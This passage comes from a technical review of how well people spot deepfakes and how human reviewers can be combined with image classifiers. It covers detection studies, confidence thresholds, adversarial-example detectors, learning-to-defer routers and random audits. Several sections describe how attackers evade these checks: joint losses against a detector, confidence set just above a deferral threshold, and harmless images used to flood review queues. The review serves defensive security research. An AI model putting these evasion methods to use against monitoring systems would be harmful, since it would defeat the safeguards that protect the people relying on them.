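In the second study, unlike the first, people outperformed the detectors. A group of 1,901 undergraduates watched 70 ten-second clips of a person talking, half of them deepfakes. They recognised 75% of the real clips and 50% of the fakes, for an overall accuracy of 63%. The better of two detectors was 49% accurate. It caught 83% of the fakes, but only because it labelled nearly everything fake, including 86% of the real clips.

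The students' graded ratings also allow a rough comparison with Deep Angel. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen real item as more real than a randomly chosen fake. A person's AUC is also their expected score in a pair task. The average AUC was 0.53 for faces and 0.67 for videos, while Deep Angel's regular visitors got 78% of their first pairs right, before any feedback. The pair format therefore explains only part of Deep Angel's high scores. Its erasures were probably also easier to see than the fakes in either student study.

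### What happens when several people judge the same video

Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) report much better results for people in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*. They showed 271 participants 20 silent five-second clips each and asked them to rate every clip on a five-point scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera". On average, 98.93% of the clips people flagged were fake (precision), and people flagged 70.72% of the fakes (recall, or hit rate).

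These figures are for groups of viewers, because Hasan and colleagues averaged all the ratings of a clip before scoring it. Each of the 320 clips had about 17 raters. Averaging cancels out much of the error in individual ratings, so a lone reviewer would probably do worse.

Recall also varied widely with the program that made the fake, from 96.1% for AniFaceDiff to 47.5% for a group of four programs, all published in 2023 or 2024, that Hasan and colleagues regard as the state of the art. They take this as a sign that people struggle with the best fakes, but the crowd's AUC for that group was still 0.91, which means the average ratings usually ranked a fake as more artificial than a genuine clip. The cut-off for calling a clip fake was too strict to reflect this, and a lower one would have caught more of these fakes while causing some false alarms.

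The reported d′ of 7.01 is not credible. The crowd raised no false alarms in most comparisons, and z(0) is minus infinity, so the result depends on the small number the analyst substitutes for zero. Counting half a false alarm among the 40 genuine clips, a common correction, gives a d′ of about 2.8, which is still very good.

Crowds can also do badly. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) used 48 videos with sound from each of two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). In each set, 12 videos were authentic and 36 had been manipulated in the picture, the sound or both. Ten paid online workers judged each video.

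Individual workers caught 45.3% of the fakes from AV-Deepfake1M and 63.3% of those from TMC, and wrongly flagged 22.5% of the authentic videos in both. A majority vote cut the false alarm rate to 8.3%, but it also lowered the share of fakes caught to 27.8% for AV-Deepfake1M and 55.6% for TMC.

Voting amplifies the majority view, so if 40% of people would notice a particular fake, a group of ten will reach a majority for "fake" only about 17% of the time. Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to workers who did well on other videos. This caught 36.1% and 66.7% of the fakes, but false alarms rose to 25% and 16.7%, and the change in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. For fakes that most viewers miss, it may work better to examine a video more closely when even a few people vote "fake".

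Workers missed about 60% of the fakes in which both picture and sound were altered, a higher share than for any other kind, possibly because altering only one leaves a mismatch, such as lips that don't fit the words. Workers who noticed a problem often misidentified its source. When they flagged videos from the TMC collection in which only the sound was altered, they blamed the picture 72.1% of the time and the sound 1.2% of the time. They were better at saying when the problem occurred, at least in the TMC collection, where at least 60% of the reported times fell close together in 25 of 33 videos. The same was true of only 4 of 31 videos from AV-Deepfake1M.

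### Why the results differ

Overall accuracy is a poor basis for comparing these studies because they used different shares of fakes. The table therefore separates discrimination (d′) from response bias (c) for untrained individual viewers. Both values are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average rates.

| Study and material | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | d′ | c |
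|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, selected faces | 31% | 33% | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Bray and colleagues, unselected faces | 52% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, videos | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 45% | 22.5% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Soprano and colleagues, TMC | 63% | 22.5% | 1.10 | 0.21 |

The studies in the first two rows used the same generator and took their real faces from the same collection of Flickr photographs. Bray and colleagues used StyleGAN2's pictures unfiltered, while Pehlivanoglu and colleagues discarded the flawed ones. This selection probably explains much of the difference in results, though Bray's participants also had only 20 images to judge and could earn a bonus for doing well. Forgers can also select their pictures, since someone setting up a fake dating profile needs only one convincing face and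 can discard the bad ones. Even without selection, accuracy on individual pictures in Bray's study ranged from 30% to 85%, and was below 50% for one picture in five.

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that people do better on video because movement provides more cues, such as inconsistencies over time. Their two studies also used different generators and rating scales, so the medium may not fully explain the difference. Soprano's two collections are both video, yet they still differ by almost half a unit of d′. The TMC clips averaged about 56 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for AV-Deepfake1M, so viewers had much longer to notice something. Hasan and colleagues found that human AUC was more than eight points higher, on a scale of 100, for high-resolution clips than for low-resolution ones.

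The share of fakes in a test can change overall accuracy even if viewers are no better or worse at judging each kind of video. Soprano's study used three fakes for every authentic video, and its crowds, judged by majority vote, had an overall accuracy of 43.8% on AV-Deepfake1M and 64.6% on TMC. A worker who called every video fake would have scored 75%. If half the videos had been fake, the crowds' same error rates for fake and authentic videos would have given accuracies of about 60% and 74%.

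Precision is even more sensitive to the share of clips that are fake. Suppose a crowd catches 70.7% of fakes, as Hasan's did, and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips (an invented figure). If half of all clips are fake, almost 99% of the clips it flags are fake. If one clip in a hundred is fake, only 42% are. The 98.93% precision in Hasan's study comes from comparisons with about equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, so a platform where fakes are rare could not rely on achieving it.

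Whether people detect fakes better than machines do depends on which detectors researchers choose for the comparison. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues deliberately used video detectors that had not been trained on the test collection, and they acknowledge that better-prepared detectors might have done better. They also mention a 2022 study of machine-informed crowds in which people and a leading detector were about equally accurate on video. In Hasan's comparison, the best of ten detectors had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.93 for the crowd, but all ten designs dated from 2023 or earlier, and many were trained on a 2019 collection of fakes.

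Testing detectors on unfamiliar fakes is fair in one respect, because attackers will use new generators. But the results support only the claim that ordinary viewers can outperform a detector on a kind of fake it was not trained on, not that people are better at judging video in general.

### Confidence and the leaning towards "real"

Every value of c in the table is positive, so people leaned towards calling things genuine. This leaning seems to persist even when people are told how common fakes are. Bray and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants knew that half of the deepfake study's clips were fake and still called 67% of all the clips authentic. Diel and colleagues report a pooled odds ratio equivalent to detecting 39% of deepfakes, which is worse than guessing. A leaning towards "real" would produce such a figure if the figure mainly reflects how people did on the fakes.

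People may mistake generated faces for real ones because generated faces look so ordinary. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces* describes an analysis that used face recognition networks to map how faces differ from one another. The generated faces were much closer to the average than the real ones. People tend to treat regular features as a sign that a face is real, so a generated face seems more genuine the more typical it is.

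People's confidence is a poor indicator of these mistakes. Bray's participants rated their confidence at 6.83 out of 9 on average, and these ratings were unrelated to whether they were right. They were about as confident on the pictures that most people got wrong as on the others. In the video experiment that Bray and colleagues describe, each clip's average confidence was between 74% and 83%, while accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%. A team that asks for a second opinion only when its reviewer feels unsure would therefore miss many errors.

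Pehlivanoglu and colleagues appear to find the opposite, that students were less confident about fake faces than real ones, but their measure of confidence restates the students' errors and does not show that they felt doubtful. They calculated confidence from the same rating as accuracy, so a student who gave a fake face 9 out of 10 for realness was recorded as having a confidence of 2, although that student was probably quite sure.

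### People who are unusually good at it

Some people do much better than average. In the face study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, individual AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.92, with a mean close to chance. Some of that spread must be luck, but each student saw every picture only once, so the researchers could not check whether the best scorers would do well again.

An employer might look for reviewers among "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (University of New South Wales, 2026) summarises a test in which they did only modestly better than other people on average, and some ordinary participants outperformed them. Their accuracy was also far below what they usually achieve with real faces. Recognising a face means telling one person from another, which is a different skill from judging whether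 the person exists. James Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks there may be a separate group of "super-AI-face-detectors". If so, an employer should test candidates on fakes directly.

Personality and computer skills do little to help in choosing reviewers. None of the traits that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues measured predicted performance on faces. On videos, students did slightly better if they scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, reported a less positive mood or were more at ease with technology. All the measures combined with age, gender and whether the clip had sound accounted for only about 10% of the differences between students.

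Experience with generative AI may help more. Participants in Hasan's study who had used such tools made fewer errors than those who had not. However, the least experienced group was only 3.4% of the sample, or about nine people. Experience was also not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

### Training

Bray and colleagues ran the clearest test of training, because they randomly assigned 280 participants to four groups. One group looked at 20 labelled examples of fake faces. Another read a list of ten telltale signs, such as mismatched earrings or distorted background text, with pictures of each. A third read the same list and saw reminders below every test image. The control group spent the time on an unrelated task.

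| Group | Fakes caught | Real faces called fake | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51.8% | 31.6% | 59.7% | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Examples | 62.0% | 40.4% | 60.5% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Advice once | 62.3% | 34.2% | 64.2% | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 69.1% | 39.5% | 64.3% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. All the trained groups caught more fakes, but they also rejected more real faces. In the group that saw examples, d′ (again calculated from the average rates) barely changed, so the training seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real faces from fakes. The advice may have improved this ability a little, but the experiment was too small to establish an effect of that size.

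Participants most often cited nonsensical accessories as a sign of a fake, but they did so almost as often for real faces as for fake ones. They mentioned odd clothing fabric and mismatched earrings less often, but the faces were usually fake when they did. A shorter list of reliable signs might therefore work better, at least until generators stop making those errors.

Training people to check the details of AI-generated faces becomes obsolete as those details improve. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, describe this approach as largely ineffective and teach people to use their overall impression of a face instead. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), a summary from the Australian National University, where Dawel works, reports that the new training succeeded. It directs attention to symmetry,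 proportion and attractiveness, which tend to be greater in generated faces. Untrained people often mistake these qualities for signs of a real human, an error the training can correct.

Other reviews are cautiously positive. Experiments that tried to improve detection reached 65.14% accuracy (interval 55.21 to 74.46%) in the analysis by Diel and colleagues, and 62.2% for still faces in the one by Stockner and colleagues. Diel's figure combines results from training with feedback, help from AI systems and deliberate exaggeration of a fake's flaws, so it does not measure the effect of training alone. In *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) call the results of attempts to improve detection mixed.

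It is much less clear whether trained people can spot fakes from a generator they haven't seen. Deep Angel's visitors practised and were tested on erasures made by a single network, and Groh and colleagues limit their conclusions to images from that network. Bray's participants were likewise trained and tested on StyleGAN2 faces. To find out, researchers would have to train people on one generator's images and test them on another's, with an untrained group for comparison.

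Training people to judge the overall look of a face might carry over to other generators better than training them to spot odd earrings, because many generators could share a tendency towards average faces. A forger who knows about the training can choose a plain, lopsided face. The training could then backfire, since reviewers would take the irregular features as evidence that the person is real.

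### What applies to adversarial perturbations

These experiments tested manipulated media, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well people notice adversarial perturbations. A viewer can spot a deepfake by its stiff mouth or impossible earring, but advice about symmetry or lip movements would not help with a perturbation added to a genuine photograph, because it leaves those features unchanged. The bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka is much more relevant evidence.

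Groh and colleagues connect Deep Angel to research suggesting that human intuition is a reliable source of information about adversarial perturbations. The connection is loose, because people in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, the best-known work of this kind, had to guess a network's wrong label, whereas people using Deep Angel had to find an edit.

The findings about how people decide are more likely to apply. A reviewer looking for perturbations also has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, and may lean towards answering "untouched" for the same reasons. Any trial of training should therefore count false alarms on clean images, as Bray's study did. Feedback is also worth testing, because people might learn to recognise one attack method's perturbations within a few minutes. These often share a texture, much as Deep Angel's erasures shared the traces of one network. That practice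 might not help people spot perturbations from a different method, just as practice on one generator may not help with another.

The deepfake results apply directly when a forger adds a perturbation to a fake to get it past a detector, which Bray and colleagues expect attackers to do as detectors improve. The reviewer then has to judge the fake more or less unaided, because the detector labels it as real. With video, they might still catch about half of the fakes, as the students in Pehlivanoglu's study did. With well-chosen still faces, the students caught 31% of the fakes and did no better than chance overall, while the detector was right 97% of the time. An attack that defeats such a detector removes nearly all of the team's ability to spot the fake, unless the perturbation is strong enough for the reviewer to see.

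## Deciding which images go to a person

A reviewer can correct the model's mistakes only on the images they see. Most vision systems process far more images than people could check, so a team needs a rule for choosing the few to send to a person. The usual rules rely on the model's confidence, a separate detector, or a network trained to decide when to hand a case over. All of these calculate something from the image, which the attacker controls. Most of the evidence on these rules comes from software tests with simulated reviewers or no reviewers.

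### Confidence thresholds

A classifier normally gives each possible label a probability. The simplest rule sends an image to a person when the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold. Chow (1970) derived the best threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*.

Let a wrong answer cost 1 and let a handover cost c, which covers the reviewer's time and the reviewer's own mistakes. (This c is a cost and has nothing to do with response bias.) If the top label has probability p, letting the model answer costs 1 − p on average. A handover is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so the rule is:

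send the image to a person if p < 1 − c

If one wrong answer is as bad as ten handovers, c is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.90. An image with a top probability of 0.80 goes to a person, because the expected loss is 0.20 from using the model's answer and 0.10 from a handover. At a top probability of 0.97, the expected loss from the model's answer is only 0.03, so the model's answer is used.

An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to set the share of images they see, such as the 5% on which the model is least confident. An attacker can then send in many harmless but confusing images to fill that 5% and push other doubtful images out of the queue.

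Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and handovers when the estimates are wrong, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. A team could require an estimated probability of 0.95 to accept a label that its model assigns too readily, and 0.85 for the rest. This helps when the model's errors follow a stable pattern, but an attacker can aim for the label with the lowest threshold.

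The attacker can also choose how confident the model will be. The attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) searches for a small change to the image that makes the target label's raw score exceed every other score by a margin κ (kappa). If κ is 0, the search can stop as soon as the target label ties with the highest-scoring other label. Each then has a probability of at most 0.5, so a threshold of 0.90 would send the image to a person. With a larger κ, the search continues until the model is more confident. If two labels hold nearly all the probability, a margin of 2.2 gives the target label a probability of 0.90, and a margin of 3.5 gives it 0.97.

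A confidence threshold stops attackers who change an image only enough to flip its label, but attackers who know about the threshold can pass it with a somewhat larger change.

### Separate detectors

A detector can work without the classifier's confidence. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built an early example, a small network that takes its input from a middle layer of the classifier and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They suggest that a face recognition system could alert a person to intervene when the detector flags a possible attack.

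Metzen and colleagues first trained the classifier and froze its parameters. They then made an attacked copy of every training picture and trained the detector to tell the copies from the originals. They tested it on an even mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and it was right more than 90% of the time for attacks that cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. They report that people could see no difference between the clean and attacked pictures at any setting they tested, so such a detector could in principle find attacks that reviewers miss.

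The detector did less well on attacks unlike those in its training set. On CIFAR-10, training on an attack that takes many small steps also prepared it for a weaker single-step attack, but the reverse was not true.

Metzen and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence. The attacker changes the image so as to raise a weighted sum of two costs:

(1 − σ) · J(classifier) + σ · J(detector)

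The classifier's loss is high when its label is wrong, and the detector's is high when it rates an attacked image as clean. The weight σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4 and a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% and reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance. Metzen and colleagues then trained a new detector against attacks of this kind, and it was right more than 70% of the time for every σ they tried.

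### How adaptive attacks defeated detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including the one by Metzen and colleagues, and defeated them all. For several of these methods, they combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra label, "adversarial". This function gives an ordinary label only if the detector does not flag the image. The attacker then runs a standard attack on the combined function, aiming for a wrong ordinary label. Any image that succeeds fools both the classifier and the detector.

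Carlini and Wagner tested the detector from Metzen's team against a stronger attack than those in the original tests. Although this attack was not designed to evade detection, the best detector they managed to train caught only 81% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 28% of clean ones, a d′ of about 1.5. It would therefore have sent more than a quarter of clean images to reviewers and missed about one attack in five. When they adapted the attack to evade the detector, it succeeded completely. The adapted attack changed images by 34% more on average, but they still looked identical to the originals. Carlini and Wagner describe training the detector in the ordinary way, so their tests do not seem to cover the hardened version.

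An attacker can fool a detector without having a copy of it. Carlini and Wagner split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained a detector of the same design on each half. They then attacked one detector with full knowledge of the classifier but access only to the other detector. The attack worked 84% of the time, and 98% when they aimed for high confidence.

Some detectors relied on quirks of the test data. One detected attacks on handwritten digits by looking for unusual activity in fine components of the image. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the digits' black borders, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in the originals but slightly positive after a typical attack. An attacker can evade this detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference disappears in colour photographs.

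A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works, because the attack itself may be flawed. One detector runs the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary. It caught 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker made no attempt to evade it, and it still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade it. They found that the quantity they were trying to optimise varied too widely for their search to work, and they succeeded after changing the method.

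### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. It treats the classifier and detector as one program that either labels an image or rejects it. The program is robust on an image, up to a budget ε, if it labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. Tramèr proved that such a program can be used to build a classifier that gives the right label under every attack up to ε/2.

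Suppose the program is robust to changes of up to 8/255 and receives an image that an attacker has changed by up to 4/255.

1. Run the program. If it gives a label, use that label. The program is right about everything it accepts within 8/255 of the original, so the label is correct.
2. If the program rejects the image, search all images within 4/255 of the submitted one for any that the program accepts, and use its label.

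The search must succeed, because the clean original lies within 4/255 of the submitted image and the program accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is at most 4/255 from the submitted one, which is at most 4/255 from the original. It therefore lies within 8/255 of the original, and the program still labels it correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

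Nobody could run this search on real images, because there are far too many candidates. The theorem is still useful for checking published claims. If a detector stops nearly all attacks at 8/255, then there is a slow classifier that resists nearly all attacks at 4/255. If researchers have never come close to building such a classifier by any method, the claim for the detector is suspect. The classifier might be possible only because it is slow. Tramèr does not rule this out, but argues that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

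Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best of 2021. One of the 12, by Lee and colleagues (2018), was claimed to handle at least 81% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 20/255, which implies a classifier with at least 81% accuracy under attack at 10/255. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 59%. Later progress has not closed this gap, as the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 review scored 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255.

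Such claims are usually inflated because the designers tested their detector only against fixed attacks. Defences with a mathematical proof of robustness fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector handled 37% of images correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a certified classifier handled 39% correctly at half that budget.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a detector that is robust up to ε, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The classifier from Bunzel's review is 18.3 percentage points less accurate under attack than on clean images. The images that make up this difference have a neighbour with a different label, so a detector built from this classifier would reject them even without an attack. It would protect about three quarters of images against perturbations of up to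 16/255.

Tramèr counts a rejected clean image as an error, which makes sense for a system that works alone. In a team, a reviewer can label the rejected image, so the rejection only takes up the reviewer's time. A detector that rejects one clean image in five could therefore be useful to a team with enough reviewers, and the theorem does not rule out such a detector. A team with few reviewers needs a detector that stops nearly all attacks while letting nearly all clean images through, and the theorem casts doubt on whether one can be built.

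The result does not cover patches. Its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two steps of 4/255 never move an image further than 8/255. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and that measure does not satisfy the inequality.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not account for the reviewer's skill at each kind of image, which may be excellent for vehicles and poor for birds. Learning to defer means training the system on the reviewer's past answers so that it can estimate where the reviewer is likely to be right. Much of the later work builds on a method from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

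Their system has a classifier h, which gives image x the label h(x), and a rejector r, which decides who answers. If r(x) is 0, the classifier's label stands. If r(x) is 1, the image goes to an expert, whose answer is m. With y as the correct label, the loss is:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. The loss is therefore the share of cases in which whoever answers is wrong. It is lowest when the system follows this rule:

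defer if the highest P(y | x) over all labels ≤ P(m = y | x)

An image should go to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. For example, if the expert is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of image, an image of that kind goes to the expert when the model's confidence is 80% and stays with the model when it is 97%.

Chow's rule is the special case in which every handover carries the same penalty. If the expert is right 90% of the time on every image, the penalty for mistakes is 0.10 per handover, which again puts the threshold at 0.90. If the expert's time adds to the penalty, the system should defer less often. Under the rule in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the system defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a set amount. If that amount is 0.05, the threshold falls to 0.85.

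The loss above is unsuitable for training a network, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a surrogate, a smooth loss whose best solution leads to the same decisions. They add one output to the network, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. Write q(y) for the probability that the network gives the correct label and q(defer) for the probability that it gives the new output. All the outputs, including "defer", sum to 1. The surrogate loss for one training image is:

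L_CE = −log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The first term falls as the correct label gains probability. The second term applies only if the expert answered this training image correctly, and it falls as "defer" gains probability. When the loss is at its minimum, each label's output equals its true probability divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and the "defer" output equals the expert's chance of being right divided by the same number. For the expert who is right 90% of the time, the divisor is 1.9, so the "defer" output is 0.47. If the most likely label has probability 0.80, its output is 0.42 and the image goes to the expert. If it has probability 0.97, its output is 0.51 and the model labels the image itself.

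Training both parts together lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier facing two groups of images, one of which the expert handles perfectly. The classifier may do badly on both groups if it learns from both, but can learn the other group well if it ignores the expert's. They include a setting, α, that reduces the weight of training images the expert gets right. An attacker could exploit this specialisation by keeping one of the expert's images away from the expert, leaving it to a classifier that has learned little about such images.

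The rule is optimal only for images like those in training. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a tank until the model gives "ambulance" a probability of 0.97. The system compares this with the expert's 0.90 chance of being right and lets the model answer, so the expert never sees the image. The attack has corrupted both the model's label and the confidence that was supposed to reveal a doubtful label. Any rule that routes images by the attacked model's output has this weakness.

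The additional "defer" output does not solve the problem, because an attacker can lower its score, much as Carlini and Wagner's attacks did with the "adversarial" label. The attacker can also raise the score on harmless images to overwhelm the reviewers.

### Deferral hardened against attacks

A team can give the routing decision to a separate network, which won't necessarily repeat the classifier's mistakes. But an attacker can target that network too, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. In their system, a router sends each image to a main model or to one of several experts. An untargeted attack makes the router pick an expert or model that will do worse than the best choice. A targeted attack makes it pick the particular expert or model the attacker wants. They mention money as a possible motive, since an expert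 who earns a fee per case could share it with the attacker.

Their defence, SARD, trains the router with the ordinary deferral loss plus a penalty for the largest change that any perturbation within the budget could make to the router's relative scores. If those scores barely change, an attacker has little chance of altering which expert scores highest.

Montreuil and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method. Suppose the main model's average loss is within *a* of the best possible, and the router's training loss is within *b* of its own best. Then the team's loss under the worst routing attack is within about *a* + 0.69*b* of the best that any such team could achieve, provided that the available networks are flexible enough. So training works towards the right goal, but the best achievable team may still perform poorly, and any given image may still go to the wrong place.

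The tests used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in a hundred categories, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 to harden the router. The team consisted of a small neural network and three simulated experts, with no human participants. The experts covered 58, 47 and 5 categories, with some overlap. Each was right 94% of the time within its own categories and guessed at random outside them. The baseline was a standard router with no protection against attacks.

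| Attack on the router | Standard router | Hardened router | Accuracy of the chosen target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% | – |
| Send images to a worse choice | 17.2% | 49.8% | – |
| Send images to the main model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Send images to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Send images to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Send images to expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

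The last column indicates how fully the attacks controlled the standard router. When the attacker chose the main model or one of the first two experts, the team's accuracy was almost the same as that of the target working alone, so the attacker had apparently redirected nearly every image. The hardened router kept most of its accuracy under these attacks, but hardening lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.8 percentage points.

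The tests leave out the attack that matters most to a team with human reviewers, in which the same perturbation keeps an image away from people and fools the main model. A real attacker would do both, but Montreuil and colleagues assumed that the perturbation affected only the router, and they scored the main model and the experts on the clean image. This is reasonable for human experts, who can usually still recognise an attacked picture, but not for the model. Sending images to the main model looks almost harmless in the table because the model then classified a clean picture.

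The same assumption makes another comparison hard to interpret. Under the untargeted attack, the hardened team scored 49.8%, but the main model would have scored 61.0% without any deferral. In a real attack the model's accuracy would probably fall too, and the team might then outscore the model alone.

A further test, on object detection, used two neural networks as the "experts", one trained on images of animals and the other on images of vehicles. The untargeted attack cut a standard team's score from 44.4 to 9.7 on a scale of 100, while the hardened team's fell from 43.9 to 39.0. Here too, nobody tested how a person would perform after the routing.

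Later work moves towards the more realistic case. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that learn to classify and to defer at the same time, and considers attacks that can change both the model's prediction and the deferral decision. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) brings together the research on robust deferral and adds methods for consulting several experts on one case. These methods could make it harder for an attacker to steer an image to a single bad judge, provided the attacker cannot stop the system from deferring.

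### Random audits

An attacker can influence any selection rule that depends on the image, but the image has no effect on random selection. If a team sends a reviewer a random 2% of the images the model has handled, an attacked image is as likely to be selected as any other, however confident the model is.

The chance of catching an attack depends on three numbers: the share of images the team audits (s), the share of attacked images that reviewers catch when they see them (h), and the number of attacked images that pass through the system (n). One attacked image escapes with probability 1 − s·h. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

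P = 1 − (1 − s·h)ⁿ

With s at 2%, h at 80% and n at 100, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. The chance reaches 50% after 43 attacked images and 95% after 186. The table uses the same 80% catch rate.

| Share audited | 1 attacked image | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 86.5% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 14.9% | 80.1% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 56.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

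The 80% detection rate is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a reviewer who compares the model's label with the picture. In the crowd-worker experiment described earlier, groups of five did not accept about 78% of the labels produced by an attack. Reviewers who look only for signs of tampering would miss most faint perturbations. If they caught 5% of the attacked images they reviewed, the chance of catching at least one in a hundred attacked images would drop from 80% to about 10%.

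Deepfakes are harder to audit because there is often no wrong label to notice. The students who judged faces in Pehlivanoglu's study caught 31% of the fakes. At that rate, the formula gives a 46% chance of flagging at least one fake in a hundred. But the students flagged real faces about as often as fake ones, so a flag from them would not indicate whether an attack was under way.

The formula also assumes that the reviewers' chance of catching one attacked image is independent of whether they caught the others. If an attacker uses the same technique every time, reviewers may catch every attacked image they see or miss every one. Suppose the 80% means that reviewers always notice four techniques out of five and never notice the fifth. The chance of catching at least one of a hundred attacked images is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 69%, and it stays below 80% however many images the attacker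 sends.

Random selection for human review works only if attackers cannot predict it. If the system checked every fiftieth image, attackers could time their uploads to avoid review, and if it selected images by their file contents, they could alter a file until it would not be selected. Auditing only the images on which the model is most confident is also risky, although many attacks will be among them. Attackers who learned of this policy could aim for a confidence just high enough to avoid deferral and just low enough to avoid the audit.

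An audit gives only a rough idea of how common attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 images are attacks, a 2% audit covers 200 images and will include two attacks on average. Reviewers who wrongly flag 1% of clean images would raise about two false alarms in the same sample. A flag is therefore a reason to examine related images, such as others from the same account or camera. The rarity of attacks also makes the reviewer's job harder.

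Random audits work against campaigns of repeated attacks but offer almost no protection against a single attack. A 2% audit would catch one 1.6% of the time, usually after the system had acted on the wrong answer. An attacker who needs to get one person past a face recognition gate, or one weapon past a scanner, can accept that risk. Auditing 10% of images would raise the chance of catching the attack to only 8%. If a single error could do serious harm, a person has to look at every image before the system acts. Even then, the same reviewers would miss one attack in five.

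## Combining a human and a machine judgement on the same image

A human-machine team has to combine the person's and the model's judgements of an image into one answer. In the most common arrangement, AI-as-advisor, the person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. Alternatively, the two can judge separately, and a second person can settle any disagreement or a program can choose between their answers by a fixed rule. The aim is complementarity, which means the team performs better than either the person or the model alone.

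Researchers have compared these arrangements on ordinary photographs, deepfakes and many tasks that do not involve images. None of these studies was designed to test adversarial attacks, so the effect of an attack has to be estimated from their results.

### How much a second judge could add

A weak second judge can help more than a strong one if it makes different mistakes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, tested this on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. They used three sets of labels from crowd workers, which were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate, and 13 classifiers, which were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate.

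Liu and colleagues took a conventionally trained classifier that was right on 84.96% of the images and paired it with a person or a second classifier. They calculated how often at least one of the two was right, which is the highest accuracy that any method of choosing between their answers could reach. This limit was 95.82% with a person who was 81.88% accurate, but only 92.34% with the most helpful second classifier, which was 89.95% accurate. The person helped more because they shared fewer of the first classifier's errors. When the first classifier was wrong, the person was also wrong 28% of the time, compared with 51% for the second classifier.

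A real team can't always tell which answer is right, so Liu and colleagues also tried a simple rule of replacing the classifier's label with the partner's whenever the classifier's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 5.09 points when the partner was a person and by 2.37 points when it was the best second classifier.

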